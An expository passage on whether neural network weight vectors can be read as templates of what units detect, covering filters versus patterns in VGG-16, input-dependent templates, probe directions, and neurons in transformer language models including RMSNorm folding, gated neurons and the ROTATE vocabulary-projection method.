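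Geirhos and colleagues conclude that such images don't explain how the network processes photographs. This is strong evidence against using the images as typical examples, but weaker evidence against using them to find out what can activate a unit, since that use doesn't require the earlier layers to respond as they would to a photograph. Geirhos and colleagues also built networks in which these images show almost anything the designer wants, while the responses to photographs hardly change. They recommend using the images to form hypotheses and testing those hypotheses with other methods.

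Real images may be more helpful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) cites research in which examples from a dataset helped people understand convolutional networks more than artificial images did. It also argues that an image may have to look unnatural to reveal that a network relies on a misleading clue, so a realistic image isn't necessarily a good explanation.

Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing a unit's best and worst inputs, and its outputs for both, isn't enough to predict its output for other inputs. Their proof lets every pixel vary between 0 and 1, and it holds even for a linear unit that takes more than one pixel. For example, units with weights (6, 1) and (1, 6) both have a maximum of 7 at (1, 1) and a minimum of 0 at (0, 0). At (1, 0), the first unit outputs 6 and the second outputs 1.

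For linear units, this result depends on the constraint. If the inputs have a fixed length instead, the best input gives the direction of the weights, and the highest and lowest outputs give their length and the bias, which together determine the unit. These measurements don't always determine a deeper unit. For example, a third-layer ReLU unit added to the absolute-value network with a weight of 5 and a bias of −4 outputs ReLU(5|x₁| − 4). Among inputs of length 1, this unit and the absolute-value unit have the same two best inputs, (1, 0) and (−1, 0), and the same highest output, 1. Both also output their lowest value, 0, at (0, 1). But at (0.6, 0.8), the absolute-value unit outputs 0.6 and the third-layer unit outputs 0.

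## Weights and detected signals in VGG-16

Activation maximisation finds an ideal input for a unit, which may look nothing like the inputs that normally activate it. One can also start from ordinary photographs, identify which part of them drives the unit's output, and check whether the weight vector points in that direction. *Learning How to Explain Neural Networks* (Kindermans, Schütt and colleagues, 2017) tested this layer by layer in VGG-16, an image network with 13 convolutional layers and 3 dense ones.

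Whether a linear decoder's weights point along the signal depends on the noise. Kindermans and colleagues use the same numbers as the earlier heartbeat example, with a signal along (1, 0), a distractor along (1, 1) and weights (1, −1). If the distractor changes direction, the weights have to turn to stay at right angles to it, whereas a change in the signal's direction affects only their length or sign. In this two-dimensional case, the direction of the weights depends on the distractor alone, so nobody could work out the signal from the weights.

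### A quality measure for estimated signals

Let y = w · x be a unit's output before the activation function. An estimator S takes the input x and returns S(x), an estimate of the part of x that is signal. Many estimators satisfy w · S(x) = y, which means that the estimated signal alone produces the full output. For any direction u that isn't at right angles to w, S(x) = uy/(w · u) is one such estimator.

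Kindermans and colleagues therefore look at what remains of the input after subtracting the estimated signal. If the estimate is good, no weighted sum of the remainder should predict the output. Their quality measure is

ρ(S) = 1 − max over v of corr(w · x, v · (x − S(x)))

A score of 1 means that the remainder is useless for linear prediction, and a score of 0 means that it predicts the output perfectly.

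In the example, the input is (s + d, d) and the output is s. If s and d are independent and both have variance 1, three candidate directions for the signal give these scores:

| Assumed signal direction | Remainder (same in both coordinates) | Correlation with the output | ρ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0), the pattern | d | 0 | 1 |
| (1, −1), the weights | s/2 + d | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| (0, 1) | s + d | 0.71 | 0.29 |

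Kindermans and colleagues compared four estimators on VGG-16:

| Estimator | Estimated signal |
|---|---|
| Random direction u | uy / (w · u) |
| Weight vector | wy / ‖w‖² |
| Linear pattern | ay, with a = cov(x, y) / Var(y) |
| Separate patterns | a₊y if y is positive, a₋y otherwise |

The linear pattern is the filter-to-pattern conversion from neuroimaging, applied to a unit's inputs. The reason for using separate patterns is that ReLU outputs 0 for every negative pre-activation. The weights therefore need to cancel the distractor only when the unit is active, and the inputs may vary quite differently when it isn't. The pattern for active inputs is

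a₊ = m / (w · m), with m = E₊[xy] − E₊[x] E[y]

where E₊ is the average over inputs with a positive y and E is the average over all inputs. The formula for a₋ is the same with the average over the remaining inputs.

### Results across the layers

Kindermans and colleagues calculated the patterns from the first half of ImageNet's training images and fitted the best predictor v on the second half. They then computed the scores on the 50,000 validation images. Each weight vector needed its own v, so they found the predictors by gradient descent, which took about a day per estimator.

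Random directions removed almost none of the correlation. The weight vectors removed some of it in the first layer, where filters often look like the edges and colours they respond to, but in higher layers they removed little more than random directions did. Both kinds of pattern removed much more in every layer. They performed about equally well in all but one of the convolutional layers, and separate patterns did best in the dense layers.

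The patterns succeed partly because of how they are computed. The formula for the linear pattern makes the covariance between the remainder and y exactly zero on the images used to compute the pattern, so it gets a perfect score on those images. The correlation that Kindermans and colleagues still found in the dense layers presumably comes from the ReLU or from differences between the sets of images. The weights barely beat random directions, and this result is more informative because the measure didn't guarantee it.

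However, the score doesn't measure the angle between the weights and the pattern. If the distractor in the example has a standard deviation of 4 instead of 1, the score of the weights rises from 0.55 to 0.88, although they are still 45 degrees from the pattern. A low score shows that the estimate misses part of the signal, but a difference in scores between two layers doesn't necessarily mean that the weights are further from the pattern in one of them.

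The measure also doesn't penalise an estimator for treating too much of the input as signal. If an estimator treats all of it as signal, the remainder is zero and can't predict the output. The comparison is fair only among estimators that, like the four above, assign the signal a single direction for a given sign of y.

The measure uses the unit's output as the wanted quantity, so anything that varies with this output counts as signal, including any distractor the unit does not cancel. The experiment therefore compares the weights with what drives the unit, which may not be a concept a person would recognise.

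### Covering parts of the image

Kindermans and colleagues explain the output of a whole network with a method called PatternNet, which works backwards through the layers as in a gradient computation but uses each unit's active pattern a₊ in place of its weights. A variant called PatternAttribution multiplies each entry of the pattern by the corresponding weight, which gives a map of how much each pixel contributed to the output.

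They tested such maps by covering parts of the image. They divided it into 9-by-9-pixel patches and summed the map's values in each. Starting with the highest total, they replaced each patch with its own average colour, up to 100 patches, or about a sixth of the image. If the map's highest values marked the important pixels, the probability of the network's original answer should fall quickly.

Maps based on separate patterns produced by far the fastest fall, and covering patches in random order produced the slowest. But maps based on the linear pattern did worse than maps based on the weights, even though the linear pattern scored clearly better on the quality measure. Maps that treated the whole input as signal did slightly better than both. A good estimate for each unit therefore doesn't guarantee a good map for the network. The test is only indirect evidence about the weights as pictures,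 because all of these maps multiply the estimated signal by the weights.

Kindermans and colleagues also point to PatternNet's clear pictures, which closely resemble the original photographs. This is weaker evidence, since a picture can resemble a photograph without showing which parts of the photograph the network uses.

### One linear map for each input

PatternNet replaces the weights with directions estimated from data. Another way to rescue the template reading keeps the weights but gives each input its own template. Consider a network with one hidden ReLU layer:

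h = ReLU(W₁x + b₁)

z = W₂h + b₂

Let D(x) be a diagonal matrix with a 1 for every hidden unit that is active for the input x and a 0 for every inactive one. Then h = D(x)(W₁x + b₁), and substituting this into the second equation gives

z = A(x)x + c(x)

A(x) = W₂D(x)W₁

c(x) = W₂D(x)b₁ + b₂

Row k of A(x) is the input-dependent template for output k. It is the sum of the active hidden units' weight vectors, each multiplied by that unit's weight to output k. *Mad Max* (Balestriero and Baraniuk, 2018) proves that the same holds for deep networks with convolutions, max-pooling and skip connections. For networks with sigmoids, such a linear map is only approximate.

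Suppose the hidden units have weights (1, 2), (2, −1) and (−1, 1), biases 0, −1 and 0, and weights 1, 1 and −2 to a single output. Three inputs of equal length then give

| Input | Weights of the active units | Template | c(x) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | (1, 2) and (2, −1) | (3, 1) | −1 | 6 |
| (1, 2) | (1, 2) and (−1, 1) | (3, 0) | 0 | 3 |
| (2.24, 0) | (1, 2) and (2, −1) | (3, 1) | −1 | 5.71 |

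The input (2.24, 0) is the template of (1, 2), rescaled to the length of the other inputs. It switches one hidden unit on and another off, so its own template is (3, 1) rather than (3, 0). So although an input's template gives the exact output for that input, it isn't necessarily the input the network responds to most. Rescaling (3, 1) in the same way gives (2.12, 0.71), whose template is again (3, 1). Activation maximisation at fixed length can stop there, because the input already points along its own gradient.

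The template equals the gradient as long as small changes to the input don't switch any hidden unit on or off, since D(x) then stays constant. Researchers had already been plotting this gradient as a saliency map, which shows how sensitive the output is to each pixel.

### Why exact templates look like noise

Balestriero and Baraniuk show templates for a photograph of an aeroplane and for a handwritten 8. They see some resemblance to the object or its negative, but concede that the templates can look incoherent.

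Matching the output exactly constrains an image's template very little, because adding any vector at right angles to the image leaves the output unchanged. For an image of 784 pixels, an exact match gives one equation for the template's 784 numbers.

The template is also a gradient, so it has to give the correct effect of a small change to each pixel. Photographs hardly vary in many directions in pixel space, so training does little to keep the slope small in those directions, as in Tanay and Griffin's tilted linear classifiers. Templates can also change abruptly between similar images, because switching a hidden unit on or off adds its entire weight vector to the sum or removes it. A layer of n ReLU units has up to 2ⁿ combinations of active and inactive units.

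Distractors add to the problem. Kindermans and colleagues point out that the gradient of a linear model is its weight vector, which is a filter rather than a pattern. Calculating a separate gradient for each image doesn't remove the difference between filter and pattern.

The template may not determine the answer either, because c(x) also contributes to the scores. Balestriero and Baraniuk trained a convolutional network on CIFAR-10 without biases or batch normalisation, which rescales a layer's values using their average and spread over a batch of images. Using only the dot products with the templates, this network classified 76.0% of the test images correctly. A network with both biases and batch normalisation classified 80.6% correctly, but its accuracy fell to 34.6% when they left out c(x).

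### The best possible templates

Balestriero and Baraniuk also work out which templates would be best in an idealised network. They assume that the network can give each training image x any templates at all, that every image has length 1, and that training minimises the negative logarithm of the correct class's probability. The squared lengths of an image's C templates may add up to at most α. *Mad Max* prints this limit without the squares, but Balestriero, Roger and colleagues (2017), in *Semi-Supervised Learning via New Deep Network Inversion*, include them, and the result requires them. The best templates are

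√((C − 1)α / C) x for the correct class

−√(α / (C(C − 1))) x for each other class

Without biases, the loss depends on the templates only through their dot products with x, and by the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality the shortest template with a given dot product is a multiple of x. Adding the same amount to every class's score doesn't change the probabilities, so the multiples with the smallest sum of squares add up to zero. The wrong classes are interchangeable, so the multiples are t for the correct class and −t/(C − 1) for each of the others. Their squares add up to t²C/(C − 1), and setting this equal to α gives the formula. With ten classes and α = 1, the templates are about 0.95x and −0.11x.

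This idealised network memorises its training images. The result treats each training image separately, so it doesn't establish what the template of a new image should look like. A template that copied the whole photograph would include the background, so it wouldn't show what the network detects. Balestriero and colleagues acknowledge that exact copies aren't ideal for real images, which contain backgrounds and noise.

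Balestriero and Baraniuk compared two networks trained on MNIST. In the larger one, the templates for the correct and incorrect classes came closer to pointing in opposite directions, as the formula predicts. But this comparison between templates doesn't test whether they look like the input. Networks usually need special training, as B-cos networks do, before their input-dependent templates become legible.

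### Probe weights as concept directions

Researchers also read weight vectors as directions in a network's hidden activations. They train a probe, a linear classifier that takes the activations of one layer and predicts whether the input contains some concept, such as stripes. *On The Variability of Concept Activation Vectors* (2025) describes the usual procedure for images, in which researchers collect activations for images with the concept and for random images, train a classifier to separate them, and take the direction perpendicular to its boundary. This direction is the probe's weight vector, called a concept activation vector, or CAV. *How Language Models Organize and Structure Moral Knowledge* (2026) also uses probe weights, comparing the vectors of separately trained probes to find out how concepts relate.

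A probe's weights, however, are a filter for the concept, and everything else the network represents about the input can act as a distractor. *Probing the Probes* (2025) adds that when a probe can perfectly separate its training examples, standard training moves the weights towards the direction with the widest gap between the two groups. That direction depends on the examples nearest the boundary rather than on the average effect of the concept.

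In *Navigating Neural Space*, Pahde, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) propose using the pattern instead. They calculate it from the activations and concept labels, without a probe. For a yes-or-no label, the pattern is the average activation when the concept is present minus the average when it is absent.

Even without a distractor, the scale of the activations can make the two directions differ. Suppose a concept moves two activations along (1, 1), and the probe's weights are also (1, 1). If the first activation becomes ten times as large, the concept direction becomes (10, 1), but the weights of a logistic regression probe fitted without a penalty become (0.1, 1). The cosine between them falls from 1 to 0.20.

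To measure the divergence in real networks, Pahde and colleagues made pairs of images with and without a known concept. They added a timestamp to photographs of skin lesions, brightened X-rays of hands and changed the body parts of cartoon birds. The difference between a pair's activations gave the true concept direction for that image. In all 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16 and all three datasets, patterns had higher cosine similarity to the true directions than probe weights did. Probe weights were better at separating images with and without the concept.

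The pattern has an advantage in this comparison because it and the true direction are both differences between activations with and without the concept. In practice, examples with the concept may also differ from those without it in other ways. For example, if most images with a timestamp show melanomas, the difference between the averages will partly reflect melanomas.

In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers*, Mehrafarin and Konstas (2026) found a similar divergence in the language models LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B. They saved hidden activations while a model reasoned through a question in writing, then inserted them into a run where the model had to answer immediately. They then trained 150 probes to predict which activations would produce the correct answer.

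The median cosine between a probe's weights and its pattern was 0.30 for LLaMA and 0.23 for Qwen. Random directions in spaces of several thousand dimensions typically have cosines of about 0.02, so the weights and the pattern are related, but they are more than 70 degrees apart. The patterns were almost identical to the differences between the group averages, with a median cosine of 0.99. They were also more stable than the weights. Mehrafarin and Konstas trained each probe five times on different selections of questions and measured the cosine between the two least similar versions. For the weights, the median was 0.82 in LLaMA and 0.84 in Qwen. For the patterns, it was 0.99 in both models.

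### What patterns gain

The choice of direction matters when researchers use it to test or change a network. TCAV, a common test, counts how often a small step along the concept direction raises a class score. Suppose the class score has weights (1, −1) and the concept moves the activations along (1, 1). The dot product is 0, so the concept has no effect on the score. But if a distractor changes the probe's weights to (1, 0.2), using them as the concept direction gives a dot product of 0.8, and the test wrongly indicates that the concept raises the score.

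Pahde and colleagues ran this test on networks that had to recognise each kind of cartoon bird by a single body part. Patterns correctly indicated the strongest possible dependence on these parts in all three network designs, but probe weights did so only in ResNet18.

They also trained networks further to stop relying on misleading clues, by penalising any effect of a concept direction on the output. In VGG-16, 62% of the importance in the explanation maps initially fell on the timestamp. Penalising the pattern lowered this share to 26%, while the best of four types of probe lowered it only to 54%. The improvement sometimes came with lower accuracy on clean images. In ResNet18, penalising the pattern reduced this accuracy from 84% to 76%, while raising accuracy on images with added timestamps from 54% to 73%, compared with at most 60% for probe weights.

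Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, give a formula that links the two kinds of direction. Let Δ be the difference between the average activations with and without the concept, and suppose that half of the examples contain it. For a direction v of length 1, let R² be the squared correlation between v · x and the concept label, and let V be the variance of v · x. Then

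R²V = (v · Δ)² / 4

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, this product is largest when v points along Δ. A least-squares probe maximises R² alone, so the activations may hardly vary along its direction, as long as that small variation correlates with the concept.

Removing a network's dependence on a filter's direction may do little to remove its dependence on the concept. For example, if the concept's pattern is (1, 0) and the filter is (1, −1), an output with weights (1, 1) is at right angles to the filter but still changes fully with the concept.

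Fel and colleagues tested this on photographs of land birds and water birds. In training, every bird appeared in front of the matching background, so a classifier could succeed using only the background. They trained classifiers on the fixed activations of the image network DINOv2 and penalised reliance on the background direction. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background was about 61% for a linear classifier when they used the direction that best predicted the background, and above 95% when they used the difference between the averages. Directions that gave somewhat more weight to variance worked about equally well, but accuracy fell when variance dominated the choice of direction.

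The probe's weights remain the better choice for detecting a concept, as Pahde and colleagues also conclude. Sparse autoencoders, which describe activations as sums of a few learned features, have separate encoder and decoder vectors for each feature. Fel and colleagues recommend using the encoder's weights to detect a feature and the decoder's weights to specify the direction in which it changes the activations.

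## Neurons in language models

Each neuron in a language model has an input weight vector, which determines when it responds, and an output vector, which determines what it adds to the network's running computation. Displaying the input weights as a picture would be pointless because they don't multiply pixel values, but they still identify a preferred input. In most current models, all input vectors to a layer also have the same length, a condition that photographs don't meet.

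### The residual stream

A language model divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and predicts the next token. In a transformer, the standard design, each token starts as a list of d numbers, its embedding. This list is the initial value of the residual stream, a vector that every layer takes its input from and adds its output to. Attention layers bring in information from earlier tokens. MLP layers, or feed-forward layers, work on one position in the text at a time, so each of their neurons receives a single vector, the hidden state at that position. After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the hidden state with a separate vector for each token in its vocabulary. A softmax turns these dot products, called logits, into probabilities for the next token.

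In the simplest kind of MLP layer, neuron i has input weights wᵢ and an output vector vᵢ. If r is the residual stream and x is its normalised version, the layer makes the update

r ← r + Σᵢ f(wᵢ · x) vᵢ

where f is an activation function such as ReLU. Biases are left out here, as many models do without them.

### Normalisation fixes the length

Most recent models normalise the stream with RMSNorm, which *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization* (2019) introduced. It has two steps:

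n = r / √(ε + (r₁² + … + r_d²) / d)

xⱼ = γⱼ nⱼ for every coordinate j

The constant ε is tiny and only prevents division by zero. The gains γⱼ are trained numbers, one per coordinate. As *Every Language Model Has a Forgery-Resistant Signature* (2025) points out, the first step keeps the direction of r and sets its length to √d. For example, n always has length 64 when d = 4,096.

The gains then stretch some coordinates more than others, so x no longer has a fixed length. But one can move them into the weights, since

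w · x = Σⱼ wⱼ γⱼ nⱼ = w′ · n, with w′ⱼ = γⱼ wⱼ

*Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) uses this step, known as folding, for RMSNorm. Folding doesn't change what the neuron computes, but it gives every input length √d. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the highest possible score is then √d ‖w′‖, and a hidden state reaches it only when it points in the same direction as w′. The fixed-length argument therefore holds exactly, apart from the tiny effect of ε.

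Reading the weights without folding in the gains gives the wrong direction. Suppose d is 2, the weights are (3, 4) and the gains are (2, 0.5). The folded weights are (6, 2), and a hidden state in that direction scores 8.94, compared with 7.35 for one along (3, 4). Forgetting to fold is easy. TransformerLens, a software library for studying transformers, used to fold the gains automatically. According to *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026), the library's new interface, released in April 2026, keeps the original weights unless the user asks for the older behaviour.

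Older models use LayerNorm, which also subtracts the average of the coordinates before rescaling. *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models* (2024) shows how to fold its gains and biases. Because the subtraction removes any component along (1, 1, …, 1), the preferred input is the folded weight vector minus its own average. The subtraction makes little difference for some models. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) found that hidden states in Meta's Llama 3 8B are on average at right angles to (1, 1, …, 1), even though the model uses RMSNorm, which doesn't subtract the average.

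In the common design, the residual stream can have any length and can grow from layer to layer, though *Sphere Retraction Normalizations* (Zhang, Su and colleagues, 2026) describes designs that keep its length constant. A neuron's input doesn't depend on this length, so a hidden state can't score highly just by being long, as a bright image patch can. The hidden state with the highest score is also the nearest to the preferred input.

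The preferred input given by a neuron's weight vector is a hidden state rather than text. Earlier layers compute the hidden state from the text so far, and there may be no text that produces the preferred one. Researchers can display an image filter's weights as an image, but to find out what a language model's neuron responds to, they have to search for texts with high scores or translate the weights into words.

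### Keys that match text patterns

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories*, Geva, Schuster and colleagues (2020) searched for the texts that neurons respond to most. They call a neuron's input weights a key and its output vector a value, because the layer works much like a memory. The layer compares the hidden state with every key, and the closer the match, the more of the corresponding value it adds to the residual stream.

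In "Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" (2021), Geva et al. studied a 16-layer model trained on over 100 million tokens of Wikipedia text, with hidden states of 1,024 numbers and 4,096 neurons per layer. They picked ten neurons at random from each layer, 160 in total. For each neuron, they computed the activation at every position in every training sentence and kept the 25 sentence beginnings that produced the highest values. Graduate students in language processing then looked for patterns that occurred in at least three of the 25.

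The annotators found at least one pattern for every neuron, and 3.6 on average. Depending on the layer, 65% to 80% of the texts fitted some pattern. In layers 1 to 9, most patterns were superficial, such as texts ending with the word "substitutes". From layer 10 on, most concerned meaning. One neuron in the last layer, for example, responded to texts about television shows. A second test removed one token at a time from the top texts of 1,600 neurons. Removing the last token changed the activation more than removing the first, but removing the last token had less effect in the upper layers, which is consistent with the annotators finding fewer superficial patterns there.

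This is reasonable evidence that the hidden states closest to a key have something in common. But three texts out of 25 is a low threshold, only one person judged each neuron, and the keys were not compared with random directions. We also can't learn much about the texts that activate a neuron moderately from the 25 best matches out of many millions.

A later paper, *Transformer Key-Value Memories Are Nearly as Interpretable as Sparse Autoencoders* (Ye, Suzuki and colleagues, 2025), gives less encouraging results. It compares neurons with the features that sparse autoencoders learn from the same layer's output. The table shows some of the paper's automatic scores for layer 13 of Google's Gemma 2 2B. For the first row, a language model described the texts that activate a feature, then used the description to predict where else the feature would be active.

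| Measure | All neurons | Ten most active neurons | Sparse autoencoder | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activations predictable from a description | 0.71 | 0.77 | 0.78 | 0.68 |
| Accuracy at recognising known concepts | 0.83 | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| One concept split over several features (lower is better) | 0.000 | 0.000 | 0.087 | 0.007 |
| Removal of a misleading correlation | 0.04 | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.00 |

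Ye and colleagues conclude that autoencoders offer only a limited advantage. However, an untrained network scores close to the trained neurons in the first two rows, so those measures are weak evidence of what the neurons have learned. Keeping only the ten most active neurons makes the activations easier to describe but preserves just 16% of the variance in the layer's output, compared with 70% for the autoencoder.

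One author also looked at the top ten texts for 50 neurons and 50 autoencoder features, without knowing which were which, and found no clear pattern for 36 of the neurons and 35 of the autoencoder features. Geva and colleagues' annotators had found a pattern for every neuron. The two studies used different models and different standards, and a pattern shared by three texts out of 25 could easily look unclear in a list of ten.

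### Mixed neurons

A neuron may also lack a clear pattern because it responds to several unrelated things. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic. Suppose that u and v are perpendicular directions of length 1. Hidden states point along u in texts about chess and along v in texts about cooking, and no text is about both. A neuron with weights w = u + v gives a score of 1 to a hidden state of length 1 along either direction, but its preferred input is a blend of the two. With a bias of −0.9 and a ReLU, the neuron is active for texts about chess or cooking, although its weights point at a combination that it never receives.

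The mismatch grows with the number of features. If w is the sum of ten perpendicular features of length 1, each has a cosine of only 0.32 with w. The blend scores 3.16, but the best input that occurs still scores 1.

The texts that activate a neuron most may not reveal the mixture either. If w = u + 0.8v, texts about chess score 1 and texts about cooking score 0.8. With enough chess texts in the data, the top 25 will all be about chess. Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues (2025) report in *Circuit Insights* that descriptions based on the most activating texts almost always capture only the dominant concept.

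Geva and colleagues print all 25 texts for one neuron in layer 5. Twenty-one end with the word "press", meaning either the news media or pushing a button. Four are about news, including three of the 21. Two others end with "switched", one fewer than the three needed to count as a pattern. We can't tell from this list whether the neuron also responds to "switched" in general.

### Gated neurons

Many newer models, including PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen, use a type of layer called SwiGLU, as *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026) notes. Its neurons are gated, which means that each has two input vectors, the gate weights g and the linear weights w. The neuron's activation is

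a = Swish(g · x) × (w · x), with Swish(z) = z / (1 + e⁻ᶻ)

Swish is close to z for large positive z and close to 0 for large negative z. In between, it dips below zero, to a minimum of −0.28.

Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, point out that a gated neuron can have strong positive or negative activations. A negative activation subtracts the neuron's output vector from the residual stream. Reversing the signs of both the input vector w and the output vector leaves the neuron's behaviour unchanged, so the sign of w has no meaning by itself. Neither w nor the gate's input vector g alone gives the preferred input. If the gate were linear, the best input of a given length would lie midway between the directions of g and w.

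Gerstner and Schütze compared the weight vectors of every MLP neuron in 12 models from the Gemma, Llama, OLMo, Mistral, Qwen and Yi families. In most neurons, g and w are nearly perpendicular. When they examined individual neurons, they often found that both vectors pointed partly towards the same concept, even though nearly perpendicular vectors might suggest two unrelated concepts. They call this pattern double checking.

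In their example, the neuron's two input vectors are g = (1, 0) and w = (0, 1), and the concept lies in the direction (1, 1). The input vectors are perpendicular, and each has a cosine of 0.71 with the concept. If both were (1, 0), the neuron would respond strongly wherever the first coordinate is positive, which is half of the plane. With perpendicular vectors, it responds strongly only where both coordinates are positive, which is a quarter of the plane. When both are negative, the activation is also positive, but weak, because Swish is only slightly below zero there. The perpendicular vectors therefore make the neuron more selective, but neither is a good template for what it detects.

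In OLMo 7B, Gerstner and Schütze found a neuron whose gate and linear weights both match the word "well". In their sample, it activated most strongly after "Oh", where the text continued with "well".

Gerstner and Schütze suggest that the two vectors are so often nearly perpendicular because double checking is useful. That may be true, but random directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are nearly perpendicular too. The evidence for double checking comes from case studies, and they acknowledge that they chose neurons they expected to be interpretable, all from the last few layers.

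In Llama 3.2 3B, about a quarter of all neurons have an output vector whose cosine with g or w exceeds 0.5 in absolute value, which is more than chance can explain. In layers 7 to 11, the share reaches half. Most of these neurons have output vectors similar to w, so when the gate is open they strengthen a direction already present in the residual stream. In the last few layers, the typical cosine between w and the output vector becomes slightly negative, and more neurons weaken the direction they detect. All 12 models show this shift.

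One weakening neuron shows why the inputs that occur matter as much as the weights. Its gate and linear weights have a cosine of −0.72, so only about an eighth of all directions have a positive dot product with both, which a strong positive activation requires. Gerstner and Schütze nevertheless found that strong positive activations were common in real text, often at punctuation marks followed by "meanwhile" or "instead".

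### Translating weights into tokens

Vocabulary projection is the most common way to describe a weight vector in words. The model already has one vector uₜ for each token t, which it uses to compute the logits. A researcher takes the dot product of each uₜ with the weight vector and lists the tokens with the highest results.

For an output vector, the result is roughly how much the neuron raises each token's logit when its activation is positive, if later layers don't change that contribution. For input weights, it is the score of a hidden state that points along the token's vector uₜ, so the list shows which predictions would activate the neuron most if they were already in the stream. The token vectors differ in length, so a long one can rank high even if it is poorly aligned with the neuron's weights. Some rarely trained "glitch tokens" have such extreme lengths that researchers exclude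 them.

Projection makes sense only if hidden states in that layer represent tokens in the same directions as the vectors uₜ. Geva and colleagues tested this for output vectors. For each neuron, they compared the top token in the projection with the token that followed the neuron's best-matching text. In layers 1 to 10, the two almost never agreed. From layer 11 on, agreement rose to 3.5%, which is low but far above the 0.0004% expected by chance. They suggest that the lower layers may represent tokens in different directions.

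In *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*, Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) consider it valid to project neuron weights into vocabulary space in early and middle layers of Gemma 2 2B, because that model uses the same vectors to embed tokens and compute logits. Their main tests on Llama 3.1 8B cover only layers 18 and 22, where hidden states are better aligned with the output vocabulary.

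### Separating mixed weights with ROTATE

For a mixed neuron, a single list of tokens blurs the concepts together, and the weight vector alone doesn't determine how to separate them. In the chess and cooking example, w = u + v, where u and v are perpendicular and have length 1. If z is any vector perpendicular to w and of the same length as w, then (w + z)/2 and (w − z)/2 are also perpendicular vectors of length 1 that add up to w. With more than two dimensions there are infinitely many such pairs, so any method of finding the right one needs further information.

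Avrahamy and colleagues take this information from the vocabulary. Their method, ROTATE, looks for directions near w that have a strong effect on a few tokens and little effect on the rest. It measures this with kurtosis:

kurtosis = average of ((logit − mean) / standard deviation)⁴ − 3

Values with a normal distribution have a kurtosis of 0. If 1% of the tokens had one value and the remaining 99% another, the kurtosis would be about 95. Avrahamy and colleagues checked that kurtosis is a useful guide by measuring it for output vectors that earlier research had linked to single concepts. The typical such vector had a higher kurtosis than 90% of random neurons from the same layers in Llama 2 7B, and 95% in OLMo 7B.

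ROTATE reflects w in a trainable mirror plane to get a new vector v of the same length. Since a reflection can turn w into any other vector of its length, this step hardly limits the search. The optimisation minimises

−λ log(1 + kurtosis of v's logits) + 1 − cos(v, w)

so λ sets the balance between a sparse list of tokens and closeness to the original weights. The result is called a vocabulary channel. The method then hides the tokens that stand out most in this channel and searches again, 50 times per weight vector.

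The channels of one gated neuron in layer 18 of Gemma 2 2B reveal two quite different functions, depending on the sign of its activation. Its gate weights have one channel for "until" and another for "negative". The neuron activates positively on code with comparison operators and on mathematical text about plus and minus signs, and negatively on phrases such as "it wasn't until 1817". Through its output channels, a positive activation promotes words such as "positive" and "negative", and a negative one promotes "wasn't", "until" and "waiting".

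To test channels more systematically, Avrahamy and colleagues sampled 100 neurons from each of four layers. A language model described every channel of the gate weights, using the channel's top 50 tokens and the texts that best matched it. From the description alone, a language model then wrote 40 sentences that should activate the neuron and 40 that should not. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the first set. The share of channels that passed is the faithfulness score:

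| Method | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| Autoencoder features, described in the same way | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| Autoencoder features, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Chance level | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

The autoencoder baselines used the features whose directions had the largest dot products with the gate weights. ROTATE did better than these baselines in every layer, although more than half of its channels in Gemma still failed the test. Describing the channels requires text, even though finding them doesn't, so the scores don't show how much one could learn from the weights alone.

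Reading off the top tokens did much worse. Avrahamy and colleagues took the 50 highest tokens in the raw projection as one channel, the next 50 as another, and so on, then described these lists in the same way. On 20 Gemma neurons, this scored 0.10, which is below chance. The sample is small, but the score is far below ROTATE's 0.46 and 0.47.

They also report that 97.1% of the top tokens in ROTATE's channels lie outside the top 200 of the raw projection, so the method does more than reorder the projection's top tokens. The typical rank was about 122,000 out of 256,000, close to that of randomly chosen tokens. The token lists alone are therefore weak evidence that a channel belongs to its neuron, and the case for ROTATE depends on tests of the neuron's behaviour.

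In one such test, Avrahamy and colleagues assigned each of a neuron's 1,000 most activating texts to the channel with the highest dot product. Removing that channel from the gate weights brought the activation close to zero, while removing another channel left it almost unchanged. Some drop was to be expected given how they assigned the texts, but the procedure did not guarantee that the other channels would have so little effect.

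The weights seem most useful for moderate activations, where lists of top texts are little help. For 150 Llama neurons, a language model compared descriptions based on ROTATE with ones that another research group had optimised on top-activating texts. On texts ranked 100th to 500th by activation, it chose ROTATE's in 63% to 69% of comparisons. ROTATE also beat a simpler baseline that combined top texts with projected tokens on these moderate activations, but the two were nearly tied on the top 100 texts.

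ROTATE can find only concepts that the vocabulary expresses. Avrahamy and colleagues note that it isn't designed to decompose some neurons, such as those that track a token's position or regulate the model's confidence.

### Weights that lead to other features

Even when a neuron or feature responds to one particular word, its input weights may not point towards that word. Golimblevskaia and colleagues give two examples from transcoders, which are wider layers trained to imitate an MLP layer while keeping only a few of their own units, called features, active at a time. A transcoder doesn't copy the original neurons exactly. Ye and colleagues compared output vectors in one layer of Gemma 2 2B and found no similar transcoder feature for 41% of the neurons.

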